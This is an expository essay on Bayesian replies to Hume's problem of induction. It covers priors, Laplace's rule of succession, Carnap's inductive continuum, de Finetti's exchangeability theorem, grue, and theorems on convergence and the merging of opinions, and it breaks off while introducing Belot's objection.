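# Bayesian responses to Hume's problem of induction and the role of priors

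## What did Hume argue, and where does a prior enter?

The problem of induction is the question of what, if anything, justifies people in drawing conclusions about things they have not observed from things they have. Someone who has been nourished by bread for years expects the next loaf to nourish too, and probably believes that bread in general does. Philosophers call these inferences inductive. The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that no reasoning supports them. He presented the argument at greater length in section 4 of *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748). Philosophers have yet to agree on a reply.

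One family of replies uses the mathematics of probability. It goes back to Thomas Bayes's *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances*, which Richard Price found among his papers after Bayes's death and presented to the Royal Society in December 1763. Bayesians hold that probabilities measure degrees of belief, and that people learn by revising these probabilities according to a fixed rule. A person's prior is the set of probabilities they assign before taking a given piece of evidence into account, and their posterior is the set they assign afterwards. Because the posterior depends on the prior as well as the evidence, a Bayesian who takes up the problem of induction has to discuss priors.

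### Hume's dilemma

Hume approaches induction through cause and effect, which he considers the only relation that takes people beyond what they perceive or remember. He argues that reasoning alone cannot discover what causes what. Even with perfect rational faculties, Adam could not have told from the fluidity and transparency of water that it would suffocate him. People learn such things from experience: they remember flame and heat together in every past case, and on seeing a new flame they infer heat. Hume argues that if reason produces this inference, it relies on the principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones and that the course of nature stays the same. He then asks whether anyone could give a reason for believing this uniformity principle.

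Hume recognises two kinds of argument. Demonstrative arguments concern relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and establish only what nobody can deny without contradiction. Probable arguments concern matters of fact.

A demonstrative argument for the uniformity principle fails because people can conceive of a change in the course of nature. In the *Enquiry*, Hume imagines something that falls from the clouds and looks like snow but tastes of salt or feels like fire, and trees that flourish in December and January and decay in May and June. These descriptions contain no contradiction, and Hume holds that abstract reasoning cannot disprove anything a person can distinctly conceive.

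A probable argument for the uniformity principle fails because it assumes the principle. Probable arguments rest on cause and effect, which we learn about from experience, and every conclusion from experience supposes that the future will conform to the past. The *Treatise* likewise argues that probability is founded on the presumption of resemblance, so the presumption cannot arise from probability.

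Hume argues that appealing to hidden causes does not avoid this problem. Someone might reason that because bread has nourished people in the past, it must have some power to nourish, and similar bread will have a similar power. But past experience shows only that those particular loaves had that power at that time. Extending the power to other loaves repeats the disputed inference from observed cases to unobserved ones.

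In the *Enquiry*, Hume also raises a puzzle about why the number of observed cases matters. Eggs look very much alike, yet nobody expects them all to taste the same after trying one. People become confident only after a long run of uniform trials. Hume thinks that if reason drew the conclusion, it should draw it as well from one case as from a hundred exactly like it, and he asks to see any process of reasoning that does otherwise.

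In *The Problem of Induction*, in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, Henderson sets out the argument as a series of premises. There are only two kinds of argument, and neither can support the uniformity principle, so no argument supports it. An inference that presupposes the principle therefore has no chain of reasoning from its premises to its conclusion. The argument reaches scepticism by adding the premise that an inductive inference without such a chain has no justification. Hume did not recommend that people stop making these inferences, and wrote that only "a fool or madman" would dispute the authority of experience. He explained them by custom, the habit of expecting what has regularly gone together to go together again.

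Scholars disagree about whether Hume was passing judgment on induction or, as Don Garrett and David Owen hold, explaining it psychologically. Millican, in *Hume's Sceptical Doubts concerning Induction*, finds no established consensus even on what Hume was trying to prove.

### Probability as degree of belief

Bayesians read a probability as a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly someone believes a proposition. Howson (2000), in *Hume's Problem*, gives the standard axioms: no probability is less than 0; a necessary truth has probability 1; and if two propositions cannot both be true, the probability that either is true is the sum of their probabilities. Degrees of belief that obey these axioms are called coherent.

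The probability of H given E, written P(H | E), is defined as the probability that both are true divided by the probability of E, provided that E has a probability above zero. Howson illustrates this with an image from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in which mud is spread over an area that represents all the possibilities. The share of mud on any region is the probability of that region. Supposing that E is true means scraping away the mud outside E and scaling up what remains until it counts as the whole, which leaves the proportions inside E unchanged.

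Bayes's theorem follows from the definition in a line of algebra:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the prior probability of the hypothesis, and P(E | H), the likelihood, is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* illustrates the theorem with a factory in which three machines make 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 items a day, with fault rates of 4%, 2% and 4%. An inspector picks up a faulty item and wants to know which machine made it. The priors are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, and the theorem turns them into posteriors of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The first and third machines have the same fault rate, so the fault doesn't help distinguish between them. The third is three times as likely as the first to have made the item only because it was three times as likely beforehand. The factory's priors come from production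 records, but Hume's problem concerns cases in which nobody can take such records for granted.

The theorem relates probabilities a person holds at one time. To describe learning, Bayesians add a rule called conditionalization. A person who learns exactly E should set the new probability of H equal to the old probability of H given E. Howson points out that E must be the strongest proposition the person has learned, since anyone who sees nine white balls also learns that at least one ball was white, and conditionalizing on that weaker proposition would generally give a different answer.

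People often want a forecast from induction. The predictive probability is the probability of the next observation given the observations so far. To compute it, a Bayesian multiplies the probability of the next observation under each hypothesis by that hypothesis's posterior probability, then adds up the results.

### Why a probable conclusion seems to escape

The first half of Hume's dilemma relies on conceivability. A person can imagine that the next loaf will be poisonous, so nobody can demonstrate that it will nourish. But imagining this is consistent with holding that the loaf will very probably nourish. As Henderson explains, the dilemma therefore leaves room for a demonstrative argument that nourishment is highly likely. If that conclusion followed from the record of past loaves by mathematics alone, the argument would not appeal to any experience beyond the record, and it would seem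 to avoid the charge of circularity as well.

The philosophers David Stove and J. L. Mackie thought that Hume had overlooked this possibility, because he used "probable" reasoning to mean any reasoning about matters of fact, not reasoning with numerical probabilities. Howson disagrees and thinks Hume's argument covers both. According to Howson, Price already believed in the eighteenth century that Bayes had refuted Hume.

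### The urn and the rule of succession

In Hume's day mathematicians mostly used probability to reason from a known cause to its likely effects. If 60% of the balls in an urn are white, and someone draws a ball, replaces it and draws again, the probability of two white balls is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. Induction runs the other way, from the observed draws to the unknown contents of the urn.

Let θ stand for the unknown proportion of white balls. Bayes, and later the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, started from a uniform prior, which spreads probability evenly over all values of θ from 0 to 1. According to Henderson, Bayes chose this prior because it makes every possible number of white balls in a sample equally probable before any ball is drawn. Laplace relied instead on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to alternatives that a person has no reason to rank.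 But in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, he calls the assessment of unequal possibilities one of the most delicate points in the theory of chance.

Suppose now that r of the first n draws are white. For a given θ, any particular sequence with that many white balls has probability θ^r × (1 − θ)^(n − r). Multiplied by a flat prior, this expression keeps its shape, so the posterior piles up around the observed proportion r/n, and more tightly as n grows. The predictive probability of white is the average of θ under that posterior, which works out as

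(r + 1)/(n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession adds two imaginary draws to the record, one white and one black, and takes the resulting proportion of white balls as the probability that the next ball is white. After 90 white balls in 100 draws, that probability is 91/102, about 0.89. After 100 white balls in 100 draws, it is 101/102, about 0.99, so a black ball remains possible.

The rule also provides what Hume asked for in his egg example, a process of reasoning that concludes more from a hundred instances than from one exactly like them. It gives 2/3 after one white draw and 101/102 after a hundred. Whether it answers the larger problem depends on what went into the calculation. Henderson identifies the rules of probability, the model of the draws and the prior. The model has a fixed proportion and draws that are independent of each other given that proportion. These assumptions seem reasonable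 for a closed urn, but for bread or the weather they are close to what Hume wanted someone to prove.

### Nine white draws

A small example distinguishes the effect of the updating rule from that of the prior. An assistant behind a screen draws balls from an urn one at a time and calls out their colours. The first nine are white. Anna, Boris and Clara all hear the calls, have coherent degrees of belief, and conditionalize. What colour should each expect the tenth ball to be?

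Anna has a uniform prior over the proportion of white balls and assumes that the assistant puts each ball back. Boris treats the draws as independent and is certain that each has a 1/2 chance of being white. Clara knows that the urn started with ten white and ten black balls and that the assistant doesn't put drawn balls back.

After nine white draws, the probability that the tenth will be white is the prior probability of ten white draws in a row divided by that of nine. Anna's probabilities are 1/11 and 1/10, which give 10/11, as the rule of succession requires. Boris's are 1/1,024 and 1/512, which give 1/2. Clara can count instead. Eleven balls remain and one is white, so her answer is 1/11.

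| White draws so far, no black | Anna | Boris | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 9/19 |
| 5 | 6/7 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 9 | 10/11 | 1/2 | 1/11 |

Before the first draw, all three assign the same probabilities to its colour. They differ over how one draw bears on another, which is also part of the prior, since a prior covers whole sequences of draws and not just the next one. Each white ball makes Anna more confident that the next will be white and Clara less confident, while Boris's confidence stays the same.

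If Clara told the others what she knows, they might well defer to her, but they would then have more evidence than nine white draws. Clara herself trusts that the balls in the urn are the ones that went in, and that they have not changed colour, because balls have behaved that way before. Hume would question that inference as readily as the one about the tenth draw.

Boris would still say 1/2 after a thousand white balls, because a hypothesis that starts with probability one keeps it whatever he observes. That stubbornness may be a good reason to avoid such a prior, but it does not violate the axioms, and Boris has followed conditionalization as faithfully as Anna has.

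So the rule and the data don't yield a prediction for the tenth draw without a prior. This raises the question of what, if anything, determines the prior a person should start from. It also matters whether enough shared observations will bring together the predictions of people who start from different priors. If nothing determines the prior, a third question is whether a person needs to justify it before reasoning from it.

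## Can logic or symmetry tell us which prior to start from?

Anna and Boris heard the same nine calls but disagree about the tenth ball because they started from different priors. If logic alone determined the right prior, at least one of them would have made an error of reasoning. Someone who started from the right prior could then answer Hume without appealing to past experience. The economist John Maynard Keynes defended a logical view of probability in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). The philosopher Rudolf Carnap developed one in much more detail in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) and *The Continuum of Inductive Methods* (1952).

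### Carnap's logical probability

Carnap wanted to define the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis. He held that this degree depends only on the meanings of the sentences that state the evidence and the hypothesis, not on what people believe. Keynes had thought that people perceive such relations between sentences by a kind of logical intuition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey's reply that he did not perceive them and wanted an argument that they exist. Carnap tried to calculate degrees of confirmation from the sentences of a simple artificial language.

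A simple language might have one property, white, and names for three balls, a, b and c. A state description specifies whether each ball is white, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of them. Carnap gives each state description a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The probability of any sentence is the total weight of the state descriptions in which it is true, and conditional probabilities follow from their usual definition. Choosing the weights therefore means choosing a prior.

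The principle of indifference gives each state description a probability of 1/8, because nobody has a reason to favour one over another. If a and b turn out to be white, two state descriptions remain, one in which c is white and one in which it isn't. They have equal weights, so the probability that c is white is still 1/2. A longer run of white balls would make no difference, because this is Boris's prior. Carnap rejected it because nobody who held it could learn from experience.

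Carnap then applied the principle to structure descriptions, which specify how many of the balls are white but not which ones. He gave each of the four structure descriptions a weight of 1/4 and divided that weight equally among its state descriptions.

| White balls | State descriptions | Weight of each, with equal states | Weight of each, with equal structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
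| 2 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Two state descriptions are consistent with a and b being white. The one in which c is also white has weight 1/4, and the one in which c isn't white has weight 1/12. Given that a and b are white, the probability that c is white is therefore 1/4 divided by (1/4 + 1/12), which is 3/4. With more balls, the same method yields the rule of succession, so Carnap arrived at Anna's predictions without mentioning an unknown proportion.

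### Dividing up the possibilities

The principle of indifference gave a probability of 1/2 when Carnap applied it to states and 3/4 when he applied it to structures, for the same balls and evidence. The same problem appears in older examples. If someone knows nothing about the colour of a book, the principle seems to give red and not-red 1/2 each. But it also gives green and yellow 1/2 each, so the probabilities of the three colours add up to more than 1.

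Continuous quantities cause a similar problem. Huemer, in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, discusses a driver who covers 100 miles in between one and two hours. Spreading probability evenly over the possible times gives a probability of 1/2 that the trip took less than an hour and a half. Spreading it evenly over the possible average speeds, which range from 50 to 100 miles per hour, gives 2/3, because a trip that short needs an average speed above about 67.

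Keynes tried to rescue the principle by restricting it to a finite list of alternatives that can't be split any further. This deals with the book, because "not red" splits into blue, green and so on. For the three balls, however, the restriction selects the state descriptions, because "two white balls" splits into three of them and they don't split further within Carnap's language. Giving the state descriptions equal weights produces Boris's prior again, which prevents learning.

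Perhaps people can recognise the natural way to divide up the possibilities, but Huemer admits that this doesn't help with induction. If someone has an unknown playing card in their pocket, 1/52 is a sensible probability for the four of clubs. Nobody would divide the ranks into three, four and everything else, then divide the fours into clubs and other suits, and conclude that the answer is 1/6. In the case of induction, though, listing every possible sequence of outcomes is about as natural as listing every possible proportion, and the first list supports the inductive sceptic.

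### Carnap's continuum

Carnap came to treat his two measures as members of a larger family. Suppose that there are t kinds of outcome, and that kind i has come up n_i times in n trials. The predictive probability of kind i on the next trial is

(n_i + λ/t)/(n + λ)

Here λ is a number from zero upwards that controls how quickly a person learns. The formula is a weighted average of the observed frequency, n_i/n, and the starting value, 1/t. The weight on the frequency is n/(n + λ), so λ works like a number of imaginary trials divided equally among the kinds of outcome. With two kinds of outcome and no failures, the formula gives these probabilities of another success:

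| λ | After 1 success | After 9 successes | After 99 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 10/11 | 100/101 |
| 20 | 11/21 | 19/29 | 109/119 |
| Growing without bound | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Anna's predictions have λ = 2, and Boris's are the limit as λ grows. Carnap disliked λ = 0 because it leads to certainty after a single success.

Logic doesn't determine which of these values to use, since every positive λ gives coherent predictions. Carnap accepted this and compared changing one's inductive method to changing a saw or a car. A low λ would work well in a very regular world and a high λ in a disorderly one, but nobody can know which world they are in without induction. Howson and Peter Urbach objected that if experience is to decide whether a value of λ is adequate, the standard for adequacy needs a justification too. The philosopher Wesley Salmon worried that Carnap's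 account makes true statements about degrees of confirmation true by definition, so it is hard to see why they should guide anyone's expectations about the world.

The probabilities also depend on the vocabulary. Carnap originally required a language to have enough basic predicates to express every qualitative attribute of its objects. His example was a language with just two, "bright" and "hot", which combine into four kinds of object, two of them bright. If λ equals the number of kinds and all nine objects observed so far are bright, the probability that the next one is bright is (9 + 2)/(9 + 4), or 11/13. Adding the word "hard" produces eight kinds, four of them bright, and the probability drops to 13/17, although the evidence about bright objects is the same. Carnap later dropped the requirement and stipulated instead that adding new families of predicates must not change existing probabilities.

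Laws raise another difficulty. With λ = 2 and two colours, the prior probability that the first n balls are all white is 1/(n + 1), which approaches zero as n grows. If the supply of balls never runs out, the law that every ball is white can't be more probable than any of these finite runs, so its prior probability must be zero, and conditionalization can't raise it. After 999,999 white balls and no black ones, a person with this prior gives a probability of 1,000,000/1,000,001 to the next ball being white, 1/2 to the next million all being white, and zero to the law.

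The law also has a prior of zero for every other positive λ, though for any finite λ the probability of its next instance still approaches 1. Karl Popper thought that universal laws about infinite domains deserve a probability of zero, but Carnap saw this as a problem. Keynes had suggested reading "all As are Bs" as a claim about any given A, in which case a high probability for the next instance may be enough. Confirming the law itself requires a positive prior for it, which Carnap's formula doesn't provide.

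Others have tried to find a principle that selects one prior. Huemer proposes applying indifference at the most basic level of explanation, which supports Anna's prior if the chance of drawing white explains the individual draws. Those who follow Hume in taking laws and chances to be summaries of events will treat the draws as more basic than the chance, and Huemer accepts that his proposal then leads to the sceptic's prior. Ray Solomonoff proposed giving higher priors to sequences that shorter computer programs can generate. But program length depends on the programming language, so someone must first choose a language. Schwarz also writes, in *The subjective Bayesian answer to the problem of induction*, that he has yet to see a careful presentation of this approach that doesn't assume the world comes as a string of properties suitable for extrapolation.

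### De Finetti's theorem

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti thought that a probability only measures someone's belief and that facts can't prove it right or wrong. He asked what follows if a person's beliefs have a certain symmetry, rather than looking for a prior that everyone ought to share. He presented the answer in lectures published in French in 1937 and in English as *Foresight* (1992).

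Here 1 stands for a white ball and 0 for a black one. A prior is exchangeable if the probability of a finite sequence depends only on its length and on how many 1s it contains. Under such a prior, 110, 101 and 011 are equally probable. Anna, Boris and Clara all have exchangeable priors, and so does anyone who uses Carnap's weights, because Carnap always gave equal weight to the states within a structure.

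De Finetti's theorem concerns sequences that could go on forever. It establishes that for every exchangeable prior over infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, there is exactly one probability distribution μ over the numbers θ from 0 to 1 such that

P(a given sequence with k ones in n places) = ∫ θ^k (1 − θ)^(n − k) dμ(θ)

The integral averages the formula for independent draws over the possible values of θ, weighted by μ. So a person with an exchangeable prior assigns the same probabilities as someone who believes the trials are independent with an unknown chance and has a prior over that chance. Anna's μ is flat, and Boris's has all its weight on 1/2.

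The proof begins with the first N places of the sequence, K of which contain a 1. Exchangeability makes every arrangement of those K ones equally probable, so the places behave like draws without replacement from an urn with N balls, K of them white. The person may not know K but has a probability for each possible value. The probability of any short sequence is therefore an average of its probabilities under the different urns, weighted by the probability of each K.

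As N grows and the short sequence stays the same length, replacing the balls matters less and less, because removing a few from a large urn hardly changes the proportions left. With ten white balls out of twenty, the probability of drawing nine white balls in a row without replacement is 1 in 16,796. With a thousand out of two thousand, it is about 1 in 521, close to the 1 in 512 for independent draws with chance 1/2. In the limit, the average over urns becomes an average over independent trials with chance θ, where θ is the limit of the proportion K/N. The distribution μ is unique because the probability of k ones in a row is the average of θ^k, and these averages for every k determine a distribution between 0 and 1.

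The theorem implies that drawing a white ball can't make the next one less likely to be white. The probability that the first ball is white is the average of θ. The probability that the second is white, given that the first was white, is the average of θ² divided by the average of θ. This is at least as large as the first probability, because the average of θ² minus the square of the average of θ is the variance of θ, which is never negative.

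Suppose someone flips one of two biased coins without knowing which. One coin has a 2/3 chance of landing heads and the other has a 9/10 chance. If the coins are equally probable, the first flip lands heads with probability 0.783. After one head, the probability of another is 0.801. The same reasoning applies after every later flip, because the remaining flips are still exchangeable after the person conditionalizes on the earlier ones. Boris's probability never changes because his θ has no variance.

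Clara's prior is exchangeable, yet nine white draws reduce her probability of a tenth to 1/11. This does not contradict the proof, because the proof requires N to grow without limit and her urn contains only twenty balls. Nobody could extend her prior to an infinite sequence and keep it exchangeable. The effect she relies on also shrinks as the urn gets larger. One white draw lowers her probability of another from 1/2 to 9/19, but with two thousand balls it would fall only to 999/1,999.

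### Exchangeability and the uniformity principle

De Finetti replaces the urn model's assumptions of a fixed proportion and independent draws with the judgment that the order of observations doesn't matter. Is this judgment the uniformity principle in another form?

Hume's principle is a claim about nature, whereas exchangeability describes a person's opinions. Someone can have exchangeable opinions about a sequence that turns out to be very irregular. Exchangeability doesn't guarantee learning either, as Boris shows. But a person with an exchangeable prior has already decided to treat unobserved and observed draws alike, and coherence doesn't require that decision.

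Exchangeability also rules out some regularities that people would normally notice. Suppose that the first ten results are 0101010101. Someone with a uniform exchangeable prior ignores the alternation, counts five 0s and five 1s, and gives a probability of (5 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 1/2, that the next result is 0.

Another person might think that each result depends on the one before it. This person has a uniform prior over the probability of moving from 0 to 1, and an independent uniform prior over the probability of moving from 1 to 0. The sequence ends in a 1, and each of the four earlier 1s was followed by a 0. Applied to these four transitions, the rule of succession gives a probability of (4 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 5/6, that the next result is a 0.

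The second person's prior has a weaker symmetry called Markov exchangeability, which means that two sequences have the same probability if they start with the same symbol and contain the same number of each kind of transition. For instance, 00101 and 01001 both start with 0 and contain one move from 0 to 0, two from 0 to 1 and one from 1 to 0. The sequence 00011 has the same number of 1s but different transitions, so it can have a different probability. In 1980 the mathematicians Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved a version of de Finetti's theorem for these priors. They showed that if the process is certain to keep returning to its starting symbol, the prior is a mixture of processes in which the next result depends only on the current one.

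This prior misses patterns too. After 001100110011, most people would expect a 0. But a 1 has been followed by another 1 three times and by a 0 only twice, so the prior over transitions gives the next 0 a probability of 3/7. A prior that takes account of the last two results would do better, but it would also miss some more complicated patterns. People who hold these different priors all expect the future to resemble the past, but in different ways.

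### Grue

Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that the problem arises even when every observation has been the same. Given some future date, an object is grue if it is examined before that date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. People who project "green" expect emeralds first examined after the date to be green, while people who project "grue" expect them to be blue. "All emeralds are grue" is a grue-type hypothesis, one that agrees with a familiar law up to some point and departs from it afterwards.

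Schwarz applies the idea to exchangeability with an example about ravens. A raven is "blight" if it is among the first 100 a person sees and is black, or if it comes later and is white. It is "whack" if it is among the first 100 and white, or comes later and is black. Suppose the first 100 ravens are all black. A person with a uniform exchangeable prior over black and white gives a probability of 101/102 to the next raven being black. A person with a uniform exchangeable prior over blight and whack has seen 100 blight ravens, and so gives a probability of 101/102 to the next being blight, which means white. Both people have seen the same birds, and both have coherent, exchangeable priors.

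Schwarz points out that beliefs that are exchangeable when ravens are described as blight or whack aren't exchangeable when the ravens are described as black or white. For infinite sequences, the only exception is Boris's prior, which treats each raven's color as independent of the others, with a 1/2 chance of being black. That prior doesn't support any prediction from experience.

Goodman argued that we can't reject "blight" just because its definition mentions the hundredth raven, since which words need a number in their definition depends on the language we start with. Someone who grew up with "blight" and "whack" would define a black raven as one that is blight and among the first 100, or whack and later. Most people are sure that "black" is the better word for making predictions, but if their reason is that familiar colours have persisted in the past, they are relying on induction to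 choose the description. Hume's principle doesn't settle the choice either, since a white raven after the hundredth would resemble the earlier ones in being blight.

### What the theorem does for Hume's problem

De Finetti did not think he had refuted Hume. He wrote in *Theory of Probability* that Hume had formulated the question correctly, but that the controversy over induction had been fruitless because it lacked a suitable probabilistic framework (quoted in Suppes, *Some Philosophical Reflections on de Finetti's Thought*). Suppes considers de Finetti the most committed pragmatist among the major figures in the foundations of probability. For de Finetti, a notion has meaning only if people know how to check statements that use it, and the purpose of probability is to make predictions.

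This explains why de Finetti was content with a symmetry in a person's opinions. He didn't need to ask whether the draws really have an unknown chance, because the theorem shows that people can make the same predictions without believing in one. Observed frequencies influence those predictions because someone who thinks that order is irrelevant, and who isn't already certain of θ, has to take account of them to be coherent. But de Finetti had no argument that everyone must think order is irrelevant, and on his view of probability there couldn't be one.

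The statistician Sandy Zabell, in *Symmetry and Its Discontents* (1988), judges that de Finetti's theory partially resolves Hume's problem if the problem is stated in a certain way. Zabell stresses that the solution depends on exchangeability, and discusses historical cases in which arguments from symmetry ran into difficulties. This assessment seems fair, since de Finetti's theorem gives a demonstrative argument from an exchangeable prior to a policy of learning from frequencies, but the argument does not apply to someone whose prior is not exchangeable.

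Schwarz is less satisfied, because a person could look at all the available evidence and become confident that the sun will explode before tomorrow without violating the axioms or conditionalization. Schwarz thinks this person is irrational and that a solution to the problem of induction should explain why. Brian Skyrms, who defends de Finetti's approach, emphasises that anyone with an exchangeable prior expects past frequencies to continue under some description. Schwarz suspects Skyrms would say that the person who expects the explosion is irrational only from the standpoint of people whose priors have different symmetries, and regards that answer as giving in to inductive scepticism.

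## Does enough evidence make the choice of prior irrelevant?

Dora and Emil are about to watch someone toss a bent coin. Each has a beta prior over its chance of landing heads. Dora's prior makes her predict as if she had already seen one head and nine tails, and Emil's makes him predict as if he had seen nine heads and one tail. After k heads in n tosses, Dora's predictive probability of heads is (k + 1)/(n + 10) and Emil's is (k + 9)/(n + 10). Boris is watching too, still certain that the tosses are independent and that each has a 1/2 chance of landing heads.

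| Tosses | Heads | Dora | Emil | Boris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0.500 |
| 100 | 70 | 0.645 | 0.718 | 0.500 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 0.694 | 0.702 | 0.500 |

The gap between Dora's and Emil's probabilities is 8/(n + 10) for every possible sequence of tosses, so it shrinks towards zero as n grows. Evidence has no effect on Boris, though. If it reduced everyone's disagreements in this way, the choice of prior would matter only in the short run, and Bayesians would have less need to explain where priors come from. Two groups of theorems give conditions under which evidence overcomes differences between priors.

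### Convergence to the truth

Joseph Doob, Paul Halmos, Leonard Savage, and later Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved versions of the following result. Suppose a person conditionalizes on one observation after another, and the complete, infinite stream of observations would settle whether a hypothesis H is true. Then the person's posterior for H almost surely approaches 1 if H is true and 0 if H is false. "Almost surely" means with probability one according to the person's own prior, so exceptions are possible, but that prior gives them a total probability of zero.

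The theorem also assumes that the prior is countably additive, which means that the addition rule holds even for infinite lists of propositions. If no two propositions on such a list can both be true, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities.

The proof relies on the fact that a coherent person's expected posterior equals their present probability. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale, and Doob proved that a martingale confined between 0 and 1 almost surely converges. Here the limit is the probability of H given the whole stream, which is 1 or 0 because the whole stream determines whether H is true.

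Some questions fall outside the theorem because no amount of data would answer them. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, imagines a coin that has a two-thirds bias towards either heads or tails and may be a nickel, a dime or a quarter. Tossing it will reveal the bias but not the denomination.

### Merging of opinions

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins compared two people's predictions in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962). They measured disagreement by the largest difference between the probabilities that the two people give to any event in the entire future. The two people's opinions merge when this difference shrinks to zero as both see more of the same data.

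The condition for merging is absolute continuity. Emil's prior is absolutely continuous with respect to Dora's if every event that has probability zero for Dora also has probability zero for Emil. Blackwell and Dubins proved that Emil's prior then assigns probability one to his opinions merging with Dora's. If Dora's prior is also absolutely continuous with respect to Emil's, her prior assigns probability one to merging too.

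QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture for economists, proves the theorem by tracking the ratio of the probabilities the two priors gave the data so far. Emil's prior gave the first 100 tosses about 479 times the probability that Dora's did, and the full 1,000 about 821 times. If the proportion of heads stays near 0.7, the ratio will approach (7/3)^8, or about 879.

Each toss multiplies this ratio by Emil's predictive probability for the result divided by Dora's. Absolute continuity ensures that the ratio almost surely settles at a positive, finite number. The multipliers must then approach 1, so the two predictions must approach each other. The same holds for predictions about the next ten tosses or the next thousand, and the full proof extends the argument to every future event.

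Boris's prior doesn't meet the condition, because he gives probability zero to the long-run proportion of heads differing from 1/2, while Dora and Emil give it probability one. Emil's prior gave the 1,000 tosses roughly 10^34 times the probability that Boris's did, and if heads keep coming up 70% of the time, the ratio will grow without limit.

Boris gives every sequence of n tosses a probability of 1/2^n, so he rules out no finite run. He and Emil disagree only about which infinite sequences are possible. But QuantEcon shows that this disagreement is enough to keep the largest difference between their predictions at 1, however many tosses they watch.

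Even when opinions merge, people agree about the next observation much sooner than about the whole future. After 790 tosses, Dora's and Emil's predictions for the next toss differ by 0.01. Yet after 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, Dora thinks the probability that the long-run proportion of heads is below 0.698 is about 0.61, while Emil thinks it is about 0.39. By QuantEcon's approximation, they would need about 485,000 tosses for their probabilities to be within 0.01 of each other for every future event.

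### Whose probability?

If every ball in an endless supply is white, Anna will never come to believe that all the balls are white, since her prior gives that law probability zero. This is consistent with the convergence theorem because her prior also gives probability zero to an endless sequence of only white balls.

Howson therefore reads the convergence theorems as facts about priors. A coherent person must be certain in advance that their posteriors will converge to the truth, but this certainty is one of their opinions and may be mistaken. Howson also cites a result by the philosopher Kevin Kelly that some hypotheses with positive priors never get a posterior above 1/2, even on some data streams that make them true.

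Physicists accept theorems with similar exceptions. Howson mentions a perfectly elastic ball that crosses a box exactly parallel to one wall, and so never takes part in the usual increase of entropy. He considers the Bayesian theorems stronger if anything, because they hold for almost any probability measure, while the physical ones usually hold for a single standard measure. This generality is less helpful for Hume's problem, because each person uses the prior in dispute to decide which exceptions are negligible.

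Statisticians sometimes avoid this by asking, for each possible chance, whether a person would find it if it were the true chance. Belot describes results of this kind that David Freedman published in 1963. For a coin, or any process with finitely many outcomes, a prior passes the test at a given chance if it gives positive probability to every range of values around that chance. Dora's and Emil's priors pass at every chance, while Boris's passes only at 1/2.

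This condition isn't sufficient when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. Freedman showed that a prior can leave the true chances open in the same sense and still make a person certain of the wrong ones. Freedman also assumed, as in the urn model, that the trials are independent and have fixed chances.

### No deadline

We can't tell from the theorems how long convergence will take. Consider a law and a grue-type rival that differs from it only after observation 1,000. The first thousand observations are equally probable under both, so they can't change the odds between them. Someone who began with odds of 99 to 1 for the law and someone who began with odds of 99 to 1 for the rival will each still have their original odds after a thousand observations. The next observation will rule out one of the two hypotheses, but other rivals differ from the law only after two thousand observations,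 or a million.

Convergence is still possible because a countably additive prior can't give much total probability to the rivals that predict a late departure from the law. Suppose a person gives the law a prior of 1/2, a departure at the first observation 1/4, a departure at the second 1/8, and so on. After ten observations that fit the law, its posterior is 1,024/1,025.

Another person uses the same numbers but starts the list of rivals at observation 1,000,001. After a million observations that fit the law, this person's posterior for it will still be 1/2. Both people are certain to reach the truth eventually, but a coherent prior can start the list of rivals arbitrarily late. Anyone who has to act after a finite amount of evidence therefore still depends on the prior.

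### Agreement about what is possible

The merging theorem applies only to people who already agree to some extent. Dora and Emil disagree strongly about the coin, but they both treat the tosses as exchangeable and leave every chance between 0 and 1 open. The theorem might not apply to either of them paired with someone who expects the coin's behaviour to change after the thousandth toss.

When the condition fails, shared evidence can even increase disagreement. Farah gives probability 1/2 to Boris's view that the coin is fair, and otherwise agrees with Anna that every chance of heads is equally probable. At first, the largest difference between her probabilities and Boris's is 1/2, because he is certain that the long-run proportion of heads will be 1/2 and she thinks this is as likely as not. After ten heads in a row, her probability that the coin is fair falls to about 0.01, while his remains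 1.

Boris's prior is absolutely continuous with respect to Farah's, so he is certain that they will eventually agree. Hers is not absolutely continuous with respect to his, and she assigns probability 1/2 to their disagreement growing towards the maximum. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart examined such cases in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* (2021) and showed that coherent people who share an endless stream of evidence can still polarize or disagree permanently.

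### Belot's objection

Belot argues that the convergence theorems count against Bayesianism as an account of rationality, because they imply that a Bayesian must be certain of success at tasks where failure is typical. He considers a person who sees an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s one digit at a time and wants to know whether it has some property, such as being periodic. The person succeeds if their probability for "periodic" eventually stays at 1/2 or above when the sequence is periodic, and eventually stays below 1/2 when it isn't.

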